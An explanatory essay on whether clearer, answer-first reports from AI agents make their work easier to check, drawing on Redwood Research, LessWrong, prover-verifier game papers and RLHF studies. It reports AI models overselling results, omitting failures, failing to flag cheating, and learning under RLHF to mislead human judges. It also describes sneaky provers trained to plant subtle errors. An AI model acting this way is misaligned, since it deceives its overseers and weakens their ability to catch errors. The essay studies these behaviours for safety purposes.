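# Does clearer, answer-first writing by AI models make their work safer by making it easier to check?

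## The claim and what it is about

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor, a terminal (a window for typing commands) or a web browser. A chatbot's user can usually read the whole answer, but an agent may work unwatched for hours and then write a short message about what it did. The person who asked for the work often decides from that message whether to accept it. Some people therefore argue that good writing matters for AI safety, because readers will catch more of an agent's mistakes if its message is plain and opens with the outcome. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also advertises plainer writing in its releases of late 2026, though mostly for other reasons.

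Translating old software is a typical job for an AI agent. A company might want to move a program from C, a 1970s language in which memory errors are easy to make, to Rust, a newer language whose compiler prevents most of them. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* that Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, took nine and a half hours over a translation from C to Rust, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 took twelve. Suppose an engineer starts such a job in the evening. By morning there are thousands of lines of new code and a one-page message from the agent, and the engineer has ten minutes before a meeting where colleagues will ask whether the new version can be released.

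### What the reviewer reads

Those nine hours are one agentic session, which is an agent's continuous work from the request to the closing message. The new Rust code is the work product, which is what the agent made or changed. In other sessions it might be a document or a financial analysis. The transcript is the full record of the session, including every message, tool call (an instruction such as "run the tests") and result. The reasoning trace is the thinking that the model writes out while it works, before it replies. The one-page message is the final report, in which the agent tells the user what it did and found.

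With ten minutes, the engineer reads the final report and perhaps opens a few files, because the transcript is far too long to read. People read English at roughly 250 words a minute, so ten minutes covers about 2,500 words. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic's guide for developers, gives a limit of 128,000 tokens for the long turns that agentic coding can produce. A token is a word or a piece of one, so a turn that reached the limit would be about 95,000 words long and take more than six hours to read, and a session can contain many turns. Anthropic also tells developers that the model's thinking counts towards the limit even when it is not returned to them, so the engineer may not be able to see all of that text.

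A careful engineer will run the tests and can inspect the code, but nobody inspects thousands of lines in ten minutes. The engineer has to choose where to look, and uses the agent's final report to decide. If the agent reports that it had trouble with the code that handles dates, the engineer opens that code, but if it leaves the trouble out, the engineer probably opens something else.

### The claim and its two parts

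The strongest form of the claim is that training models to write plainly and put the outcome first would prevent harm, so developers should count it as safety work. On this view, a person who judges hours of an agent's work from one page depends on that page for nearly everything. If the page is muddled, the person either gives up and approves the work or approves it without having understood it, and so lets through errors and any steps the agent took outside its permissions. A plain page that opens with the outcome lets the same person, in the same time, see what happened, compare it with what they asked for, and know what to check.

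Clear wording and answer-first order are separate properties, and a report can have one without the other. Suppose the translation is finished except that three of the 400 tests still fail, all in the date code. An agent could say this in one plain sentence at the bottom of the page, below five paragraphs about how it set up the compiler. The wording would be clear, but an engineer who stopped reading halfway down would miss the failures. Or the agent could open with "Port done modulo dt-shim, 3 xfail on parity". This report is answer-first because it states the outcome before the reasons and details, but only someone who already knows the project's abbreviations could understand it.

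Clear wording affects whether readers understand the sentences they reach, while order affects which sentences they reach before time runs out and what they already believe when they reach the evidence. An engineer who has just read "the translation works" may check the supporting details less critically than one who reads the details first. So an experiment in which people did better with plainer wording would not by itself support putting the answer first.

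Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a text and check what it says. It depends on the reader, so the line about the dt-shim may be perfectly legible to the colleague who wrote the date code. "All tests pass" is easy to follow, but a reader can check it only if the agent also names the tests and the command that runs them. Training a model to be easy to check may make it less accurate, and this loss is called the legibility tax.

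The 2026 post *superhuman articulacy as an llm safety target* explicitly argues that how well AI models communicate is a safety matter. It appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum that carries much writing on AI safety. The post says that current models communicate badly given how capable they are as agents, and that better communication would be useful for safety and perhaps necessary. It attributes failures of communication between agents and their operators to two factors, articulacy and truthfulness. Articulacy is a model's ability to say precisely and readably what it means. Truthfulness is its tendency to report accurately what it did, what it saw and what it does not know, and the post also includes under this term the tendency to look for missing information before answering.

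In the engineer's case, an agent's report can easily be truthful without being articulate, or the reverse. An agent that writes "three date tests fail" in impenetrable shorthand is truthful but inarticulate. If it clearly writes "all 400 tests pass" when three of them fail, it is articulate but untruthful, and the engineer is worse off, because a reader of the shorthand at least knows that something needs explaining. Plain, answer-first writing is a matter of articulacy, so a developer could improve it a great deal without changing how truthful the agent is.

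### How Anthropic presents clearer writing

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Opus 5.5*, has the statement closest to the claim. It says that the model "leads with what matters", avoids jargon and follows the user's own rules for writing, and that this makes it "a better partner over long sessions". Anthropic adds in the developer guide that the model tells the user plainly what it did, what it found and what it needs, both in updates during a session and in the summary at the end.

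"What matters" is a looser standard than answer-first. In the engineer's case, it might be the outcome, a warning, or a question that only the engineer can settle. The model chooses, so if it misjudges which of its results are important, it can lead with what it thinks matters and still put the three failing tests at the bottom of the page.

Anthropic makes similar statements in two later announcements, both of which discuss safety in a separate paragraph. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) says that this cheaper model for everyday tasks, like Opus 5.5, writes more clearly than the previous generation. The claim appears in a paragraph labelled "Collaboration", alongside early testers' view that the model is a better partner than Sonnet 5. The paragraph on alignment and safety covers a behavioural audit and safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. *Introducing Claude Fable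 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found these models, the company's most capable, clearer than their predecessors, in a paragraph that also covers speed and price. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) likewise lists lower price, higher speed and clearer communication together as the opening items of the "official pitch".

Anthropic presents clear writing as making its models easier to work with, but its evidence of their safety is mostly about what they do. The safety paragraph in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, which puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. It adds that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go beyond the limits set for it, and that it resists prompt injection (instructions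 that an attacker hides in material the model will read) better than Opus 5. The trust and safety passage on the product page covers testing before release and safeguards against misuse, but doesn't mention clear writing.

Anthropic does touch on checking in one sentence on that page, writing that Opus 5.5 explains its changes to code in plain language "so engineers can review and trust them quickly". Faster review improves safety only if the engineer catches at least as many errors as before, or spends the time saved on further checks. If the code is wrong, trusting it quickly is the failure that review exists to prevent. A few lines later, the company recommends the model for long-running work "with minimal oversight" and then praises its clear reports. A customer could reasonably read the two together as a reason to supervise less.

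Anthropic has an ordinary commercial reason to emphasize clear writing. According to Oberoi, the company acknowledged that communication had been a concern for users of Opus 5, and early testers of Opus 5.5 found its messages easier to take in at a glance. These are impressions of how the messages read, and they don't include a count of the errors anyone found or missed.

A later count would also be hard to interpret, because more than the writing changed between the two models. In the developer guide, Anthropic reports under knowledge work rather than communication that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than Opus 5 to give an incorrect figure or cite the wrong source. If the engineer's company accepted fewer faulty results after switching models, the cause might be clearer reports or fewer faults to miss. To separate the two, a researcher has to keep the work the same and vary only the writing.

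### Three questions

The claim that clearer reports make agents' work safer combines three questions: whether the text is easier to read, whether reviewers catch more errors, and whether less harm results. Each question needs its own kind of evidence, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

The simplest question to settle is whether a text is easier to read. A researcher can time readers, test their comprehension or ask which of two versions they prefer. The testers' praise for the recent Claude models is reasonable, if limited, evidence on this question, since people generally know whether they found a page hard to read.

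Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. It is usually measured by the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers pass as right. Suppose 20 of a company's sessions in a month end in faulty work. If reviewers pass 8 of them, the false acceptance rate is 40 per cent; if clearer reports reduce the 8 to 5, the rate falls to 25 per cent. The share of good work that reviewers reject should be measured too, because reviewers could reach a false acceptance rate of zero by rejecting everything. Easier reading could raise or lower the false acceptance rate. Readers who understand a report have a better chance of spotting its errors, but they may also take fluent prose as a sign of competent work and check it less carefully.

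Harm depends on more than the reviewer. A rough formula for the harm that gets past review is

harm = N × e × f × c

where N is the number of sessions, e the share that end in faulty work, f the false acceptance rate and c the average cost of a fault that gets through. Before the improvement, the company lets through 100 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 faulty results a month, and afterwards 100 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 5. But suppose that its managers like the new reports so much that they hand twice as much work to agents. The number becomes 200 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 10, more than at the start, although every single review has become more reliable. The average cost can move too. If clear reports help people to catch small slips and do nothing for the rare expensive ones, f falls and the damage hardly changes.

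The formula also leaves out harm that happens before anyone reads the final report, which arrives after the session ends. If the agent deleted a customer database in its third hour, a plain first sentence about the deletion helps the engineer restore the data sooner but cannot prevent the loss. Preventing it requires changing how the agent acts or having a person or program watch it while it works.

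*The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues that in the models on public sale in August 2026, the part that talks to the user did not seem to control the part that writes the code or prose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, starts from his own observations of two models, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, not from a controlled experiment. If the argument is right, a developer could train the talking part to write more candid reports without making the agent work much more carefully.

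## Why clearer reports should help, and what the argument assumes

A reviewer has to find each claim in a final report, find the evidence for it, test that evidence and decide what to do. Clear wording can shorten these steps, so the same reviewer can check more claims in the same time. The argument doesn't require the agent to work more carefully, so it could hold even if Yudkowsky is right that the talking part of a model controls little.

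The engineer with the Rust translation first has to pick out the sentences that could turn out to be false. "397 of the 400 tests pass" is a definite claim, but nobody could say what would refute "Date handling is largely in good shape." The person who asks for the work can help by saying at the start what would count as finished, as Osmani (2026) advises users of Anthropic's coding agent to do in *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code*. In one of Osmani's sample requests, the job is done when all the payment code uses the new software, the old software is gone and the tests pass, so the reviewer knows in advance which three claims to look for.

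A good report can nearly eliminate the search for evidence. When an agent audits many services for the same bug, Osmani suggests that it finish with one table listing each service, a yes or no, and the evidence. The reader can open the relevant line in seconds if the evidence column gives a file name and line number, but still has to search the transcript if it only contains the word "verified", even though the table looks just as tidy.

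Clear writing saves the least time in testing. A set of tests that runs for eight minutes will take that long however the report is written, though a report that gives the exact command spares the engineer from working it out. Some tests take very little time. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* (2026) describes a return to a paused project whose notes listed fourteen code repositories that still needed converting. A check of about two minutes showed that the count was wrong, because other work had already emptied some of the listed repositories and people had created new ones that were not on the list. The note was clear and had been accurate when it was written, so better wording would not have helped, although a date beside the count might have prompted the check sooner.

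To decide what to do, the reader needs to know what would happen if a claim were false. The same author recommends deciding what to check by considering the consequences of believing the summary, since an outdated count could send agents to redo finished work. Osmani's advice is more about order than wording, and tells users to start, after a long run, with what the agent needs from them.

### What the saved time is worth

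Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a final report makes 40 claims, 4 of them false, and the reviewer has 30 minutes. The reviewer picks claims at random and recognizes 80 per cent of the false ones among those checked. The average number of errors found is then

errors found = (T / t) × (4 / 40) × 0.8

where T is the time the reviewer spends and t is the time each check takes, both in minutes. (T / t cannot exceed 40, the number of claims.) With a muddled report, each check takes 3 minutes. The reviewer gets through 10 claims, meets one false claim on average, and finds 0.8 errors. With a clear report, a check takes 1 minute, so the reviewer gets through 30 claims, meets 3 false ones and finds 2.4 errors. The agent has made the same mistakes in both cases.

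How much a clearer report helps depends on what the reviewer does with an error. Some reviewers send the whole job back as soon as they find one, and under the same assumptions the clearer report raises their chance of finding at least one from about 60 per cent to about 98 per cent. A reviewer who has to find all four errors has only about a 12 per cent chance of doing so, even with the clearer report, because ten claims go unchecked and the reviewer misses one in five of the false claims they do check.

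The gain also depends on the reviewer using the full half hour. A reviewer who is satisfied with the polished report after 10 minutes has made only 10 checks and finds an average of 0.8 errors, the same as with the muddled report. The company still benefits from saving 20 minutes of the reviewer's time. A reviewer who stops after 5 minutes finds an average of 0.4 errors, half as many as with the muddled report.

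### What the example takes for granted

The example keeps the catch rate at 80 per cent however fast the reviewer works. That is reasonable if the reviewer used to spend the two minutes saved on each check finding files and decoding shorthand, but not if the reviewer spent them testing. If the catch rate on one-minute checks fell to about 27 per cent, the reviewer would again find only 0.8 errors in 30 checks.

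The rate could also fall because of the kinds of mistakes agents make. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, examine plans to have AI agents do alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. They argue that training on human approval makes a model's output look correct to human judges, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. In one of their examples, an agent writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals its purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer checking the experiment's logic might never think about the file name. And because agents produce so much work, people may feel pressed to review it quickly.

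This argument is theoretical and concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Checking whether 400 tests pass is not such a task, so it is safer to assume a steady catch rate for the engineer than for someone reading an agent's case that a new model is safe to release. To improve human judgement, Bowkis and colleagues suggest, among other things, interfaces that make review easier, for instance by requiring agents to point out their important decisions. They expect such measures to be insufficient for the hardest tasks.

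The example also assumes that the 40 claims cover everything the reviewer needs to know. A reviewer could check all 40 and never learn of a failure that the agent left out. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research describes this pattern in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based on large tasks given to Claude Opus 4.5. When the model stopped early, its output often listed at length what it had done and left out or played down the rest. Most items on such a list may be true, and clear wording would make them quicker to confirm, but the reviewer could look for omissions by comparing the list with the original request or by asking the model. Greenblatt found that when asked whether it had completed the full instructions, the model typically said at once that it had not.

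### Overseeing stronger systems and handing over control

The LessWrong post on articulacy extends the argument from single reviews to the supervision of AI systems in general. Its author separates articulacy from truthfulness, so the post covers what better expression would achieve by itself and leaves overclaiming and concealment to other work. The author claims that articulacy helps people oversee stronger systems, delays the point at which they must hand over control, and makes a misleading message better evidence of untruthfulness.

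The claim about stronger systems concerns scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI models whose work people cannot fully judge unaided. In many scalable oversight methods, one model examines another's work and reports to a person. The author reasons that as the actions and motives of AI systems become harder to understand, the reporting models will have to explain them more clearly, or the person won't be able to follow. This is plausible, because people can't act on a warning they don't understand.

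But the reporting model also has to be right. Greenblatt writes in the Redwood Research post that AI reviewers give a reasonable picture in fairly simple cases. In harder cases, an agent's write-up sometimes convinced them that it had achieved something it had not, occasionally even when they had been told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. If a write-up fools a reviewer that writes clearly, the person reading the review gets a clear account of something false. Bowkis and colleagues add that some solutions to alignment may rest on arguments that people cannot follow at all, which would limit how much good explanation can help.

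A commenter on the LessWrong post warns against training a strong model to explain things clearly by rewarding it when a weak model understands. This would be cheap, but the commenter thinks a weak model misunderstands in different ways from a person who lacks the background, so the strong model would learn to write for weak models instead of people.

The second claim is that clearer reports could delay handoff, the field's term for turning work over to AI systems. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes full deference as letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. It argues that avoiding full deference becomes less competitive or feasible as the systems improve. The LessWrong author expects handoff to come in each field when human oversight becomes the bottleneck. That would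 happen later if people could absorb the systems' work faster.

In the checking example, the team checks claims three times as fast, so it can keep up with three times as much work. If its agents' output doubled every six months (again an invented figure), it would triple in about nine and a half months. A single improvement in clarity therefore gives the team a fixed amount of extra time before it falls behind, and less if output grows faster.

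The value of the delay depends on how developers use it. Greenblatt argues in the earlier Redwood Research post that handoff will go well only if the AI systems do good work on open-ended tasks that are very hard to check, and Greenblatt sees the most overselling on those tasks. Several more months of human supervision would help if researchers used them to work on that problem. However, the LessWrong author concedes that articulate models are easier to delegate to, which would speed their spread through the economy and might speed up AI development. If the team in the example responded to better reports by tripling its agents' work, it would use up the whole delay at once.

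### Misleading messages as evidence of untruthfulness

The author's remaining claim can be put into numbers. If models wrote superbly, bad writing would no longer be a likely explanation for a misleading message, and untruthfulness would become a more likely one. Suppose that 9 per cent of an agent's messages mislead through poor writing and 1 per cent through untruthfulness, with no overlap. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has been observed, yields

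P(untruthful | misleading) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 10 per cent

If better writing cuts the 9 per cent to 1 per cent, the probability becomes 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01), or 50 per cent. Anyone investigating a thousand messages would then have 20 misleading ones to look into instead of 100, and would find the same 10 cases of untruthfulness.

The calculation assumes that readers notice every message that misleads through poor writing, and that untruthful messages are as easy to notice as before. But the training that removes muddled sentences might also remove the odd phrasing that used to make readers suspicious. The table therefore keeps the first assumption and a fixed rate of 10 untruthful messages per thousand, but varies how many of those 10 readers notice.

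| Misleading through poor writing, per 1,000 messages | Untruthful messages that readers notice, out of 10 | Chance that a noticed misleading message is untruthful |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 9% |

When readers notice half of the untruthful messages, each misleading message they find is over three times as informative as it was before the writing improved, but they now miss five untruthful messages where they used to miss none. If they notice fewer than one in nine, the evidence is weaker than before. Clear writing might instead make untruthful messages easier to notice, because a reader can compare a definite statement with the record. Finding out which effect is larger requires experiments, including those in which models learned to persuade people of wrong answers.

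Honest mistakes complicate the calculation further. Greenblatt reports in the same Redwood Research post that models were sometimes wrong about a key fact, seemingly because another model's output had misled them. Such a message may be well written and sincere. If 3 per cent of messages misled in this way, the probability of untruthfulness after the writing improved would be 1 in 5 rather than 1 in 2.

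The LessWrong author also uses "untruthfulness" more broadly than "lying", to include overclaiming. Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, and suspected that habits picked up in training and motivated reasoning caused most of the overselling. So if a message had a 50 per cent chance of being untruthful, the chance that the model meant to deceive anyone would be smaller.

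### Objections

A model can state a falsehood as clearly as a truth, so a grader who scores only clarity will give both high marks. One commenter on the LessWrong post argues that communication matters most for safety when what the user will accept differs from what is true. If users in that situation prefer a falsehood they like to the truth, training on their ratings will favour the falsehood.

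Developers could partly answer this objection by also scoring each claim against the transcript, so that a false claim loses marks however well it reads. Clarity also makes some falsehoods easier to expose. An engineer can refute a false claim that "all 400 tests pass" with one command, but "largely in good shape" is too vague to refute. This advantage applies to claims that a command can settle, provided that somebody runs the command.

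It is less convincing when a report misleads without containing a false sentence. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt also describes having several agents work in parallel on raising a score, then asking a model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach did much better than it should have because it was cheating. A close reader could have worked this out from the summary, but the model didn't flag it, and Greenblatt wasted time having the model merge the approaches and tune the result. When asked directly, the model immediately said there was cheating. This could count as a failure of articulacy, since the important fact was hard to find, or of truthfulness, since the reader was left with a false impression. An answer-first rule might have made things worse, because the inflated score was the most obvious result to open with.

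The LessWrong author acknowledges that better writing may also be more persuasive. Explaining and persuading both depend on predicting what a reader will believe after a given sentence. The author replies that researchers don't have to stop alignment work because of an unavoidable risk of misuse, but also shouldn't pursue everything that would help alignment when considered in isolation. A developer can't tell whether reports explain or merely persuade by measuring only user satisfaction, but it can find out by including faulty work in its tests. Reports that explain should lead reviewers to accept more of the good work and less of the bad, while reports that merely persuade will lead them to accept more of both.

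Another objection is that smarter models may learn to write well anyway, in which case safety researchers could spend their time elsewhere. The recent record is mixed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* quotes a customer who found Opus 5's responses "clearer and more concise" than those of Opus 4.8 on open-ended analysis. But Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, writes that within a week of Opus 5's release in July 2026, users were complaining that it buried answers in explanation and created more review work than it saved. Two months later, early testers were praising Opus 5.5 for its clarity.

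The LessWrong author suggests two reasons why greater ability might not be enough. Developers often grade a model's work with another model that can see the whole transcript, so the model being trained has little reason to make its messages understandable on their own. Agents also get much more practice writing to other agents and later versions of themselves than to people. If this is right, developers could fix much of the problem by changing whom they train models to write for. One commenter already gets much better results by asking models to look up a guide to good writing in the relevant genre before they start.

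The author also thought the commercial incentive was too weak for companies to make clear writing a priority. Anthropic's advertising of plainer writing in late 2026 counts against that, and customers may well push companies to fix unreadable reports, since they can easily see the problem. Omissions are harder to see, and customers can't complain about an unreported failure that they never discover. In April 2026 Greenblatt gave about a 70 per cent chance that the overselling and related behaviour described in the Redwood Research post would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like Greenblatt's own, but thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks that are very difficult to check.

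## Experiments that train models to write checkable answers

When developers train a model only to get answers right, its work can become harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems, as they report in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. They rewarded the model only for correct final answers, so nothing in the training kept the working readable. Accuracy rose, but the model began to solve each problem several ways, and late in training its written solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking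 these solutions as when checking less optimized ones.

### The prover-verifier game

The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model (the prover) that writes solutions and a small model (the verifier) that scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Both came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier's initial training (pretraining) used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

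The prover's solutions count as checkable if two conditions hold. Completeness means that the prover solves the problems correctly and the verifier accepts its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those from a prover of the same kind that has learned to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues proved that, in an idealized game where the verifier commits to its strategy first, these conditions hold exactly when the players can reach an equilibrium, a state in which neither gains by changing strategy. The proof assumes that provers can write any possible solution. Real models can't, so the researchers aimed for an approximation.

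In each round of training, the researchers first train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect solutions to the same problem. They then train the prover against that verifier on a separate set of problems. A prompt randomly assigns the prover either a helpful role, in which it should solve the problem correctly, or a sneaky role, in which it should include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The reward depends on the role, on whether the answer is correct, and on v, the amount by which the verifier's score exceeds the average for the prover's other attempts at the problem.

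| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and more convincing than average | +v | −v |
| Wrong, and more convincing than average | −v | +v |
| No more convincing than average | −1 | −1 |

The reward is therefore highest for a helpful solution that is right and convincing, or a sneaky one that is wrong and convincing. The next round's verifier trains on examples that include solutions from both roles, so a trick that fooled the previous verifier is less likely to work again. Both models restart each round from their original weights, and only the mix of examples changes.

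One of OpenAI's sample problems shows how the sneaky solutions changed between rounds. Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36, which anyone who knows the times tables would catch. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic was correct, so a reader could find the mistake only by going back to the question.

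The helpful prover's solutions became plainer. Before the game, the model had calculated Shawna's age as 3² = 9, which is the right number but the wrong operation. By round 5, it restated each fact from the problem before using it and worked out one age at a time. Its solutions still ended with the answer, so the experiment is evidence about clear working but did not test answer-first order.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, which gave the prover the verifier's score for any solution that fitted the prover's role and a fixed penalty for any that didn't. Under this reward, the helpful and sneaky provers developed styles different enough for a very small model to tell apart. The researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognize the styles instead of the errors. People also risk missing errors if they trust a report because it looks like good reports they have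 seen before.

### What human judges caught

In the main human study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers dropped four people who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they did as well as they had on the starting model's solutions, while the prover solved many more problems than the starting model. The game therefore left the text about as legible as it was at the start, when the model had just trained on maths written by people, but no more legible.

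People judged the sneaky prover's solutions fairly accurately at first, but their accuracy fell as the rounds went on. This result comes from an earlier pilot with ten judges and a one-minute limit. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because the judges saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could explain the fall, but practice couldn't, because it would have made the judges more accurate.

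If the pilot's result holds, solutions that are hard for the small verifier to judge are also hard for people to judge. That supports using the verifier in training, but it also means the training produces a model that is good at writing subtle errors. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same network with two different prompts, so a developer who released the helpful prover might also release the ability to write such errors on request.

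### The legibility tax

OpenAI reports that the game improved the model's accuracy half as much as rewarding correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies at 60 per cent with the game and 80 per cent without it, a legibility tax of about 20 percentage points. Together, the two reports would mean that the starting model solved about 40 per cent.

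A loss of accuracy that large can cancel the safety benefit. The model trained with the game would get 40 of every 100 answers wrong, compared with 20 for the model trained for correctness alone. Because the checkable model gives twice as many wrong answers, fewer would get past review only if people accepted them less than half as often. OpenAI's figure suggests an improvement of roughly that size, since people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions. If their false acceptances followed their overall error rate, about as many wrong answers would get through with either model. For example, if reviewers passed 15 per cent of the checkable model's wrong answers and 30 per cent of the other model's, six wrong answers in every 100 would get through in both cases. Reviewers of the checkable model would also send back far more work to be redone.

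Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overstated how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write checkable answers. The prover worked out each problem in the same text that the verifier scored, so demands on its style may have limited what it could solve. The researchers could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow. They suggest letting one model solve the problem in any form and training another to turn the result into a readable proof. They add that this might also be safer, because training pressure on a model's thinking could teach it to hide its intentions.

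### Separating the solver from the writer

Kim and Lee built such a system by first training a solver only for correctness and then leaving it unchanged. A translator model rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it, while keeping the solver's answer. The game otherwise works much as before. A faithful translator earns its reward by keeping the answer and convincing the verifier, while a sneaky translator earns its reward by convincing the verifier of a wrong answer. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer in advance so that it can avoid it.

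The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model released in 2023, and the verifier was even smaller. Before training, the Llama model solved 9.6 per cent of 1,024 grade-school maths test problems. The trained solver solved 57.0 per cent. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time and scored 56.9 per cent, so translation lost almost no accuracy. In Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game, the prover scored only 22.3 per cent.

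Separation may not explain the whole gap. The prover in the ordinary game had to write its proof without reasoning first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have been another main cause of its low score. They observed that the translator's output generally became shorter and more structured over two rounds of training, but they ran no human study, and nobody has measured whether people catch more errors in it.

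A translator also has to handle the problems that the solver got wrong, which were 43 per cent of the test set. It must keep the wrong answer, and in the theoretical version of the game it gets a higher reward for making that answer more convincing. In training, Kim and Lee reversed the sign of the reward in these cases, so more convincing versions got lower rewards. But they also gave a larger flat penalty to any version that the verifier scored below average, so the translator never got its highest reward by making a wrong answer look wrong.

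Applying the idea to agents raises another difficulty. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. That is reasonable in maths, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the solver found the answer. But the engineer with the Rust translation wants to know what the agent did during nine hours, and a tidy account of steps it never took would pass this test if the conclusion matched. A translator for agents' reports would need a stricter test that compared each claim with the transcript.

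Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, avoid the loss of accuracy in a different way, by rewarding a model both for correct answers and for output that a second model can't tell apart from human work. In bug fixing, the trained model succeeded as often as one trained for correctness alone and made significantly smaller changes to the code. In a simple test, the method also nearly eliminated reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the intended task) while scores stayed high. Smaller changes give a reviewer less to read, but people also write plausible code with bugs in it, so a reviewer may still miss errors in code that resembles human work.

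### Training on human approval

Developers more commonly train models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the original model to score well with the reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects people's ability to catch wrong answers.

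The study used two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write tests and run the code. The judges evaluated 250 problems per task, without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

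Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on human judgements of arguments on the same kind of question, and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. They had too few human judgements of code to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot, people mostly tried a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

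The table gives the change in how often judges approved the model's output, and the false acceptance rate on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
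| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval was unearned. The judges tried at least as hard as before. When checking the programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Training on approval rewards whatever gets work accepted, and it made the model's arguments easier to follow but its programs harder to follow. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. Afterwards it argued consistently for the wrong answer and invented more believable evidence. After training, its programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Judges who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One wrong program passed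 all four of a judge's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for actual correctness and had people judge 160 of the same problems. False acceptance rose much less than it had under the approval rewards. On the questions, judges often chose "unsure" because the model had not been trained to explain itself persuasively. On the programs, judges' confidence matched actual correctness better than before.

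These findings are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than the paper suggests. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the training had cut the passages very short. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage at all. A model trained this way can still learn to sound right, even though it has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

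Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages and a newer model that had room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. That pattern was also absent when they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, so full passages were not the only cause, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. The programming setup had cut off about a third of the problem statements and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may itself have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues say the original researchers consider the missing information part of the design, since human evaluators also work with limited information.

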